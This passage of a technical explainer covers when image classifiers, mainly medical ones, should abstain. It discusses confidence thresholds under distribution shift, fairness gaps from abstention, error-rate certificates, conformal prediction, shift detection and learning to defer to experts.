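The second test used each network's uncertainty to decide which of the main classifier's answers to withhold. The networks ranked differently than in the first test, with the scanner networks generally leaving more errors among the remaining answers than networks trained for the main task did.

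A network that has learned to recognize scanners is sensitive to texture and noise, which vary between machines. But an image from an unfamiliar machine can still show a femur clearly. The main classifier's accuracy fell at the second site and fell further in the African clinics, so the shift did signal lower accuracy for each group of images, but it did not predict well which images within a group the classifier would get wrong.

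The best detector also depended on how the unfamiliar images differed from the original ones. When they came from the same source but showed other parts of the anatomy, networks trained for the main task detected them best by a wide margin.

### Worsening images

A confidence threshold is most useful when a model makes many errors, but that may also be when its confidence is least reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Each network abstained on the 10% of pictures it was least confident about. This raised accuracy on clean pictures, but the gain shrank toward zero as the pictures got worse, and became slightly negative for four networks.

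Part of that decline is arithmetic. If a network is right 15% of the time, declining a tenth of the pictures can raise its accuracy to 16.7% at most, even if every declined answer was wrong. The table shows this limit for cloud, along with a fairer measure of how well confidence ranked the answers:

| | Clean | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
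| Largest possible gain from declining 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Distance from a perfect ranking (0 is perfect, 1 is random) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The last row divides the published excess area under the risk–coverage curve by the excess expected from a random ranking, which is −a ln a for accuracy a. The ratio is approximate because the published figures are averages over networks and collections. Confidence still ranked answers better than chance under the heaviest cloud, but it was much less useful.

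Lehmann and colleagues also counted the pictures in the sixth row of the earlier table. Across all the corruptions, 9.9% of pictures had features that had moved more than the median distance from the clean version, a confidence above 90%, and a wrong answer. A confidence threshold would let these through. A novelty score might catch some of them, since their features had moved, but Lehmann and colleagues didn't test this.

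Rabanser's 2025 thesis reports a similar pattern for everyday photographs, using CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with distortions at five levels of severity. The area between a network's accuracy–coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ranking grew from 0.004 on clean pictures to 0.106 at the highest severity. Some growth is inevitable when the network makes more errors, because even a random ranking gives an area of about 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. The thesis concludes that abstention no longer isolates the easy cases under strong shift, and recommends pairing it with a better ranking method or a shift detector.

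Rabanser also tested on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting cancer in which the test slides come from a different hospital. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, uses the same collection and reports that a softmax threshold had an AURC of 0.010 on slides like the training data and 0.143 on slides from elsewhere. This result is probably more relevant to a clinic because nobody artificially distorted the slides.

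Novelty scores can also fail when the data shifts. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict patients' survival from medical scans, after changes in how the scans were made. Some scores rated familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. Scores designed for classifiers treat high raw outputs as a sign of familiarity, but the unfamiliar scans had made the model predict a higher risk, which raised its raw outputs.

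### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while doing little for the patients who most need it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. In each dataset, an ordinary model learns a shortcut that works for most cases but fails for at least one group.

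In the X-ray dataset, the model looks for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. Such a model does badly on patients who have fluid but no device. Those are the patients a doctor most wants to find, because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. The group with the lowest accuracy did not share equally in the improvement:

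- On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.
- On the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose a little and then fell.
- On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

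To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. For a model with two categories, confidence c depends on the probability p of the chosen category:

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is zero when p is 50% and 1 when p is 88%. The margin m is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. A confident correct answer therefore has a large positive margin and a confident error has a large negative one. With a threshold of τ, the model declines everything between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is:

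$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold removes cases from the middle, and accuracy then depends on how the right-hand tail compares with the left-hand one. Suppose that the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in their averages:

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Share answered at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
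|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 77% | 44% | 91% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The threshold helps A more than B and harms C. In group C, the model has more confident errors than confident correct answers, so removing the doubtful cases lowers accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, a higher threshold helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and hurts one that starts below. The X-ray group started above 50%, but its margins were skewed toward confident errors, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

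They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. The researchers also proved that a threshold can never beat the imaginary model for the worse group if the two groups' margins have the same shape, from a family that includes bell curves, and differ only by a shift, as A and B do here. The X-ray margins roughly fit that description.

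A model can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. In the example, members of group B get an answer less often than members of group A, and the answers they do get are less reliable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with little training data, so a model that abstains above an uncertainty threshold will send more of their cases to a person. Whether this harms them depends on how easily they can reach that person.

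### Remedies for unequal abstention

Jones and colleagues propose making the model's accuracy more equal across groups before adding a threshold. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its average error on whichever group it currently does worst on. Accuracy in the worst group then rose steadily as coverage fell, at about the rate of the imaginary even-handed model, although small gaps remained on the X-rays and one set of bird photographs. The method needs a group label for every training case, so for the X-rays, somebody must already have realized that chest tubes matter and recorded which patients had them.

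*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that abstains from predictions that appear unfair as well as uncertain ones. In a test on predicting people's income, abstaining on uncertainty alone left false-negative rates (the share of positive cases a model misses) up to 40 percentage points apart between groups, with the widest gap between white men and Black women. The fairness-aware method reduced the largest difference between groups to 20 points, and a stricter setting nearly eliminated it. Overall performance was slightly better when the model abstained on uncertainty alone.

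A model is harder to judge on very small groups because they provide few cases. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold penalizes people for belonging to a small group. Its method uses evidence from the larger group they belong to, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent answer. This makes sense if the small group resembles the larger one. But in a dataset made up mostly of adults, the method could use evidence from adults to give answers about children, which is the kind of error abstention was meant to prevent.

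Developers don't always check for these gaps. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) introduces a model that learns when to abstain and tests it on tasks that include estimating children's bone age from X-rays. Its ethics statement warns that the model may abstain at different rates for different groups and says this was not audited.

### Should the errors it prevents decide how good a detector is?

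Researchers usually test a novelty detector by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and measuring how well it separates them. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for most of the field, because researchers tend to say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes but don't count those mistakes. Under this test, a detector's score rises when it accepts a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong, and falls when it accepts an unfamiliar image that the classifier gets right.

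The word "unfamiliar" is also vague. Suppose a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown a kind of ape missing from its training pictures. Researchers could reasonably call the picture familiar or unfamiliar, but whether the classifier labels it correctly is a matter of fact. Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose scoring every method, whatever it is meant to measure, by the errors among the cases the model answers. They use AURC for this, a measure that Traub and colleagues later criticized.

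By this standard, plain softmax confidence did best or nearly best on familiar data and on every kind of shift except new categories. These are some AURCs for one type of network, where lower is better:

| Test | Highest softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Wildlife photographs from new locations | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| Digits missing from the training data | 0.147 | 0.124 |
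| Animals and vehicles sent to a digit classifier | 0.053 | 0.049 |

In the first two tests, a correct answer is available and the network often gives it, so flagging unfamiliar pictures discards correct answers. In the last two, every answer about an unfamiliar picture is wrong, so unfamiliarity is a good sign of error. This also explains how softmax could do well here but be nearly useless in Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks, which measured only whether a score could spot unfamiliar images.

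The opposing view is that a program should decline a case nobody has validated it for, even if its answer would have been right. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes this position on images unrelated to a medical program's task, saying that software should filter them out before the classifier runs. Few people would object to an eye clinic's program rejecting a chest X-ray. The nine-year-old is a harder case because the model may well read her photograph correctly.

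The best argument for declining her case is that nobody knows how accurate the model is on children. To score a detector by the errors it prevents, developers need the correct answers for a good number of cases. If they had those for children, they could measure the model's accuracy on children and, if it was good enough, add them to the validated population and stop declining them. Without such data, the model might be right about 95% of children or 70%, and a clinic that accepts its answers is relying on luck. Jaeger and colleagues' test can help developers choose a detector using groups they have data for, but it can't show that the model is safe for other groups.

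An error count also leaves out harm from correct answers. If the program correctly reported that the woman with the rare disease had no diabetic retinopathy, her case would count as a success.

Declining to answer also has a downside, even when nobody can measure it. Srivastava and colleagues' network read the Indian photographs nearly as accurately as the American ones, and under a strict rule those patients would have gone without its help. If the alternative is a ten-week wait for a specialist, as it could be in Thailand, some patients may be better off with an unvalidated answer, provided they and their doctors know it is unvalidated.

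Much of the disagreement is about what the methods are for, as Jaeger and colleagues partly recognize. They accept the usual test when there is no classifier whose errors could be counted, and they ask researchers to state their method's purpose. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by how well it spots unfamiliar images if it is meant to tell a hospital that its images have changed, and by the errors it prevents if it is meant to decide which patients a doctor should see. If the purpose is to enforce the limits of the validated population, the share of outside cases a program declines matters even if many of its answers to them would have been right.

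A maker that has some labeled cases from an outside group can report both the share its detector declines and the model's accuracy on all the cases, including those the detector declines. If the detector declines 90% of photographs from an untested camera but the model is as accurate on that camera's photographs as on any others, the maker has good reason to validate the camera properly and add it to the product label.

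## What can be guaranteed about the cases a model answers

A maker that measures its model's accuracy on photographs from an untested camera has only a limited number of labeled cases, so a good result could be luck. Statistical guarantees bound how much of the result could be due to luck. The simplest guarantees cover only new patients from the same population as the test cases. Others allow the population to change but need further assumptions and far more data.

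### How many cases a certificate needs

Suppose the eye-screening model abstains when its confidence is below a fixed threshold, and its makers want to show that fewer than 10% of its answers are wrong. They collect new photographs until the model has answered n of them, then check those answers. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of all n answers being right would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29. So 29 answers with no errors are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%.

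The makers need 46 answered cases if there is one error and 61 if there are two. They have to choose the number in advance, because adding cases until the model passed would give a bad model many chances to pass by luck. Only answered cases count, so if the model answers for half its patients, they need about 58 patients to get 29 answers.

A good model can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of getting 29 answers right in a row. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a maker needs 179 answered cases from one group of patients to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that this model's error rate in that group is below 10%. The model can make up to 11 errors in those 179 cases and still pass.

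The number rises if the maker wants a separate certificate for each group, such as each age band or camera. With fifty certificates, each at 95% confidence, a few could be wrong by chance. To keep the chance of even one wrong certificate at 5%, the standard correction allows each group only a fiftieth of that, or 0.1%:

| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
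| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of cases needed per group rises fairly slowly as the number of groups grows, but much faster as the true error rate approaches the limit. With a 10% limit, a true error rate of 9% requires roughly 25 times as many cases as a rate of 5%, because the gap to the limit is one-fifth as wide.

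Having a model abstain more often can lower its error rate on the cases it still answers, which makes it easier to certify that the rate is below a given limit. Priye and colleagues tried this with a skin-lesion classifier that was right 86% of the time. With an error limit of 20%, they could certify it to answer every case if all cases were treated as one group, or 72% of cases if each of the seven predicted lesion types needed its own certificate. With a limit of 10%, those figures fell to 52% and 46%.

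Another option is to merge small groups until each has enough cases. But a certificate for a merged group covers only the group's average, so a model could pass on "patients under 30" while doing badly on the nine-year-olds among them. Priye and colleagues recommend keeping groups separate when they matter for fairness or legal reasons. They tested similar restrictions on a program that sorts users' requests into 18 areas. When they did not allow merging across areas, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 areas had any certified answers.

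### When conditions change after certification

A certificate applies to the population that supplied the test cases. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when that population changes. They used another program that sorts requests into categories, with a 10% limit on errors. Some requests fit none of the categories, so any answer to them is wrong.

In their first test, they raised the share of such requests from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. With the old threshold, only 75.3% of the program's answers were right. They then gave more weight to test cases of the kind that had become more common, and chose a new threshold. When they knew exactly how the mix had changed, accuracy rose to 93.5%, but the program answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the change, it answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% accuracy, which was below the target.

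In the second test, the requests stayed the same, but some answers that had been right became wrong. Reweighting can't correct this change, called concept shift, because the inputs are the same. When 5% of the program's confident correct answers became errors, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, with coverage of 52%. When 10% did, Priye and colleagues could not certify any threshold in any run, so the program had to abstain on everything. Raising the threshold could not help because about a tenth of even the most confident answers were now wrong.

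Regular spot checks were slow to catch a smaller change. A monitor with labels for 5% of requests detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set is a list of possible answers guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Unlike Chow's rule, the method does not need the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the sets get larger but the guarantee still holds.

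The fastest version, split conformal prediction, works with a finished model. For a 90% guarantee:

1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the true category.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, list every category whose score is at or below the threshold.

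If the threshold is 0.7, the list includes every category with a probability of at least 30%. In a two-category model, a photograph with probabilities of 97% and 3% gets one category, while a photograph with 60% and 40% gets both, which amounts to abstaining.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. With the new patient's score there are 100 scores in all. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have come in is equally likely, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true answer is on the list. For n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the score with this rank, rounded up:

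$$(1 - \alpha)(n + 1)$$

With eight calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There are only eight scores, so there is no ninth smallest score, and the program has to list every answer.

Patients drawn at random from one population are exchangeable. Patients photographed with a new camera are usually not exchangeable with earlier ones.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the sets could contain the true answer 92% of the time for most patients but only 60% of the time for a small group. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no method can fix this completely. When the answer is a number, such as a blood pressure, any method that guaranteed 90% for every kind of patient in every possible population would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

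The guarantee also applies to all the lists together, not separately to those with a single answer. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients get both categories. Those lists can't be wrong, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows could fall among the 600 patients who got one answer, an error rate of 16.7%. A clinic that wants a limit on selective risk therefore needs the binomial certificate, even if its program uses conformal prediction.

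### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues measured how much an ordinary conformal guarantee can weaken under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes. They used 1,503 NASA measurements to predict the noise made by airfoils, which are shapes like the cross-section of a wing. The predicted ranges were built to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% of the time after the researchers changed the mix of airfoils.

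The correction gives each calibration case a weight, which is how common cases like it are in the new population divided by how common they are in the old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If women make up half of the validated population and three-quarters of a new clinic's patients, and the two populations are otherwise alike, each woman has a weight of 1.5 and each man a weight of 0.5. The threshold is then the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of the sum, which includes the new patient's own weight. The new patient's true score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely bad.

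A very unusual case can therefore get a list of every possible answer. Suppose that 99 calibration cases each have a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 12. The new case's share of the total is:

$$\frac{12}{99 + 12} = \frac{12}{111} = 10.8\%$$

The calibration cases hold only 89.2% of the weight, so the running total never reaches 90% at any finite score. Every answer therefore passes, and the program has in effect abstained. This happens whenever the new case's weight is above 11. With more calibration cases, the new case's weight would have to be larger.

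With the correct weights, the airfoil ranges contained the true value 90.8% of the time. However, results varied more from one random split of the data to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases did much of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is:

$$\hat{n} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

If 90 cases have a weight of 1 and nine have a weight of 10, the 99 cases are worth about 33.

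In practice, the weights have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues did this by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no labels from the new population. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p), so a p of 50% gives a weight of 1 and 92.3% gives a weight of 12. This worked well on the airfoils, which have only five input measurements, but estimating such ratios for photographs is much harder. Even on the airfoils, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 99%.

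The weights measure how the new population differs from the old one, not how unusual a patient is. If the woman with the rare eye disease comes to a clinic where her disease is exactly as rare as it was in the validation data, her weight is 1 and she gets no extra protection. If the old population included no children, a child's weight is infinite and the theorem does not apply, because it requires every kind of patient in the new population to have been present in the old one. A program that used the infinite weight anyway would list both answers for every child.

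*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar method for label shift, where only the prevalence of each disease changes. Neither method corrects for concept shift.

### Rejecting inputs to limit errors anywhere

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that allows new inputs of any kind, even ones chosen by somebody trying to fool the model. The program gets labeled training cases from one population, P, and a batch of unlabeled cases from another, Q. It then produces a classifier and a rule for which cases to reject. With high probability, both of these will be small:

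- the share of cases from Q that the program answers wrongly;
- the share of cases from P that the program rejects.

Without the second limit, a program could avoid errors by rejecting everything. There is no fixed limit on how many cases from Q it may reject, because Q might consist entirely of cases it should reject.

For example, suppose patients have a disease exactly when one blood measurement lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, everyone between 4 and 6 has the disease, and everyone below 2 or above 9 does not. The lower limit could be anywhere from 2 to 4 and the upper limit anywhere from 6 to 9. If the program abstains on new patients in those two ranges, it can't misclassify the others.

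Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to more complicated rules:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled cases.
2. Search for a second classifier that agrees with the first on every training case but disagrees with it on as many of the new cases as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no second classifier disagrees on more than a small share, ε, of the new cases.

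The true rule is one of the possible second classifiers, since it agrees with every training label. If the first classifier were wrong on more than ε of the remaining cases, the true rule would disagree with it on more than ε of them, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training case, so with enough training data it will reject few new cases from the same population.

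The program needs the whole batch because some problems don't show up when patients are examined one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model trained on lung scans from before COVID-19. Each new scan might look normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans would be suspicious. They tested a simple version of this idea on handwritten letters, adding to the test set thousands of nearly identical copies of letters their classifier had misread. Their method rejected most of the copies, while SelectiveNet, which chooses what to answer without seeing the batch, got them wrong.

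The guarantee has demanding assumptions:

- The same rule must determine the right answer in both populations. If the correct diagnosis for a given photograph changes, the guarantee fails.
- The true rule must belong to a family that the developers chose in advance, and the labels must follow it without error.
- The program must be able to find the best-fitting member of that family, which can take an impractical amount of computing even for simple families.

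It also needs a lot of data. The theorem measures how flexible a family of rules is by a number d, its VC dimension, which is 10 for linear rules based on nine measurements. With n labeled and n unlabeled cases, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the program rejects at most ε* of the cases from P and answers at most 2ε* of those from Q wrongly, where:

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

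For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are about 10% for rejections and 20% for errors. Lowering the error limit to 1% would take around 60 million labeled cases. The formula gives no useful limit for a large neural network, because its d is far higher. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some of this need for data is unavoidable. For some families of rules, halving the combined rate of errors and rejections takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning without a shift.

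Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best rule in the family is wrong on up to 2% of cases in each population, no method can always keep both rates below 5%, however much data it has. Doctors often disagree about borderline photographs, so a medical model is likely to face this limit.

Even a low error share can be misleading, because it is measured over all new cases, including the rejected ones. If a program rejects 90% of a new clinic's patients and gives wrong answers for 2% of all the patients, a fifth of its answers are wrong.

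Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method as a substitute for representative data. Their example is software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph and fails on dark-skinned faces because it was trained mostly on light-skinned ones. Abstaining more often on dark-skinned people could also harm them, and the researchers would rather developers collect better data or not use machine learning for the task.

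### Later work on faster algorithms

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a less demanding goal. The program may reject a whole batch of new cases, but it must accept any batch that comes from the training population and make few errors on any batch it accepts. An eye clinic would therefore have to accept or reject the images from its new camera as a whole. The paper gives efficient algorithms for several families of rules when the training inputs follow a mathematically convenient pattern, such as a bell curve.

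*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if nothing is known about the training inputs, an efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole batch can be turned into an efficient method for deciding about each patient, even though the second task seems harder. When the batch method rejects, it has found a difference between the old and new cases. The paper's procedure uses that difference to split the possible inputs into regions, then runs the batch method again within each. It rejects individual cases in regions that contain almost only new ones, and answers in regions where the batch method accepts.

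The result also implies that the easier task, rejecting whole batches, must be computationally hard for some simple families, including linear rules, because rejecting individual cases was already known to be hard for them. Klivans and colleagues got around this for linear rules by letting the program request the right answer for any input it selects. This would be difficult in practice when the program makes up the input, since a doctor could not easily label a made-up photograph.

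*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the developers know how the training inputs are distributed. Its algorithm repeatedly looks for regions where new cases are far more common than expected from the training data, and rejects them. This makes some families of rules much faster to learn, but labeling errors still greatly weaken the guarantee. One term in the limit on errors counts the training error twice and divides it by the permitted rejection rate. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of training cases and the program may reject 10% of cases from the training population, that term alone can reach 20 percentage points.

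*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to programs that carry out a series of actions. It concludes from this research that a guarantee that holds under any shift has to either assume something about the problem or let the program decline some cases. For medical images the available theorems need both, and their numerical limits are too loose for a product label. Their main practical value is the idea of looking for a second classifier that fits the old data equally well but disagrees on the new cases.

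### Checking for harmful shifts without labels

Most guarantees apply only if the population has not changed, so a clinic needs a way to check. One way is to test whether a batch of recent inputs could plausibly have come from the same population as the validation data. A batch can reveal changes that no single case would, such as a gradual rise in patients' ages. But the test also responds to changes that hardly affect accuracy, such as the switch from American to Indian photographs in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment.

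In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when a model's accuracy has probably fallen. D3M generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all plausible given the training data. It runs them on a batch of new cases and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. Before deployment, the developers measure this rate on many batches of familiar cases. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the rate on a new batch is higher than on 90% of the familiar batches.

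The researchers compared D3M with older methods on data where they knew that models did worse. These are the shares of shifts that four of the methods detected from batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases:

| Method | Slides, 10 | Slides, 20 | Slides, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 20 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 16% | 38% | 87% | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Classifier that separates old from new cases | 11% | 59% | 59% | 15% | 51% | 98% |
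| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The slides are Camelyon17 tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, and the heart data are patient records from different hospitals. Detectron, which also measures disagreement, did slightly better than D3M overall. But it needs the original training data and has to retrain models at the clinic, and a maker may not be allowed to share the patient records in that data. D3M's detection rate on the heart data fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20, probably because its results there varied widely between runs.

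Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and applied it to later ones. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell, and every method detected the change.

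Ordinary variation would still cause some alarms. At the 10% rate used in the comparison, a clinic that photographs 400 people a day and tests the photographs in batches of 50 would get nearly one false alarm a day. Any method that uses only inputs can also miss concept shift, such as the improvement in heart-surgery survival that made EuroSCORE overstate risk.

### Estimating accuracy before deployment

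Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error rate at a new hospital before the model is used there. They use labeled cases from an old hospital and unlabeled cases from the new one. Their method corrects both for the different mix of patients at the new hospital and for missing outcomes at the old one, where outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test.

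The basic idea is to weight each labeled patient at the old hospital by two factors:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \frac{1}{\text{chance that a patient like this got the test}}$$

If a type of patient is three times as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and doctors at the old hospital tested half of those patients, each tested patient gets a weight of six. Weights this large make an estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston combine them with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. The combined estimate is less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the second model.

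The researchers tested their estimate on records from American intensive care units, with a model trained at one hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age and race. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true error, their estimate was the least biased at all three target hospitals. With real outcomes, they estimated that for one test for heart problems, the model would do considerably worse at two of the target hospitals than its results at the original hospital suggested. Nobody could check those estimates, because the true outcomes of untested patients were unknown.

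The method assumes that every kind of patient at the new hospital also appears at the old one, and that each kind had some chance of getting the test. Developers can partly check these two assumptions. The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded traits have the same risk at both hospitals, and that doctors' decisions to test depended only on those traits. Developers can't test these last two assumptions with the available data. When Ulichney and Coston violated either of them in simulations, every method they compared, including their own, became increasingly biased.

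A hospital that doubts these assumptions can label some of its own cases and certify the model on those instead.

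## What happens to the cases a model declines

Guarantees about a model's error rate cover the cases it answers, but the patients whose cases it declines still need a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic's model answers 80% of cases and gets 3% of those wrong, while staff diagnose the other 20% and get a quarter of them wrong. The clinic's overall error rate is then 7.4%, and about two-thirds of its errors come from the cases the model declined.

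### Silence, flags and deferral

If a program gives no result, somebody has to notice and arrange a retest or referral, as staff in the Thai clinics had to.

A flag leaves the prediction on the screen and adds a warning that it may not apply. This assumes that readers can discount a prediction they have already seen by about the right amount.

Deferring a case to a person assumes that the person has time for it, is more likely than the model to get it right, and will judge it as well as they would have without the model. Simulations usually assume that deferral doesn't affect people's judgment, because they combine a model's answers with readings that doctors made earlier without AI.

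### Why the least certain cases may be the wrong ones to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this assumes the expert who takes over is equally reliable on every case. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The model should still answer those cases, rather than defer them, if the doctor is even worse at them.

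Their alternative, learning to defer, treats the model and the expert as a team. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyze most closely, the quantity to minimize is the team's error rate:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1 - d_i)\,m_i + d_i\,e_i\right]$$

Here dᵢ is 1 if the program defers case i and 0 if it answers, mᵢ is 1 if the model is wrong about the case, and eᵢ is 1 if the expert is wrong. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. Developers can also add a penalty for using the expert's time, and the program then defers only if the expert's probability of being right exceeds the model's by at least that penalty.

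Suppose a clinic has 300 doubtful photographs, 100 of each kind below, and its ophthalmologist has time to read 100:

| Kind of photograph | Model right | Ophthalmologist right | Correct answers gained by deferring all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline signs | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Cloudy lens | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| Marks that the patient's records would explain | 85% | 97% | +12 |

The model alone would classify 215 of the 300 photographs correctly. If the clinic defers the photographs the model is least certain about to the ophthalmologist, the total falls to 213. If it defers those the model is most certain about, the total rises to 227, because she can look up the patient's history. Even if she had time to read all 300, leaving the borderline photographs to the model would raise the total from 230 to 232.

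Mozannar and Sontag train a network to do this by adding "defer" to its list of categories. For each training case, the loss is:

$$-\log p_{\text{true}} - a \log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The number a is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise, so training rewards putting probability on "defer" only where the expert succeeds. With ideal training, "defer" gets a higher probability than every answer exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. For the photographs in the last row of the table, "defer" would get 0.97/1.97, or 49%, and the model's best answer 0.85/1.97, or 43%, so the model would defer. For the borderline ones, "defer" would get 37% and the best answer 38%, so the model would answer.

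Training the two parts together also lets a limited model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can separate its categories only with a straight line, and an expert who is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. If the model is trained on everyone, it might draw a line that works for neither group, but if its training takes the expert into account, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one. To train a model this way, developers need a record of the expert's decisions on the training cases.

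### When the expert is out of their depth too

A system that refers cases to an expert estimates her accuracy from cases she has already read. If an ophthalmologist has spent her career on adults, her past accuracy is weak evidence of how well she would read a photograph of a nine-year-old's eye. A system trained on adults may send her the photograph anyway, because it has no data on how well she or the model performs with children.

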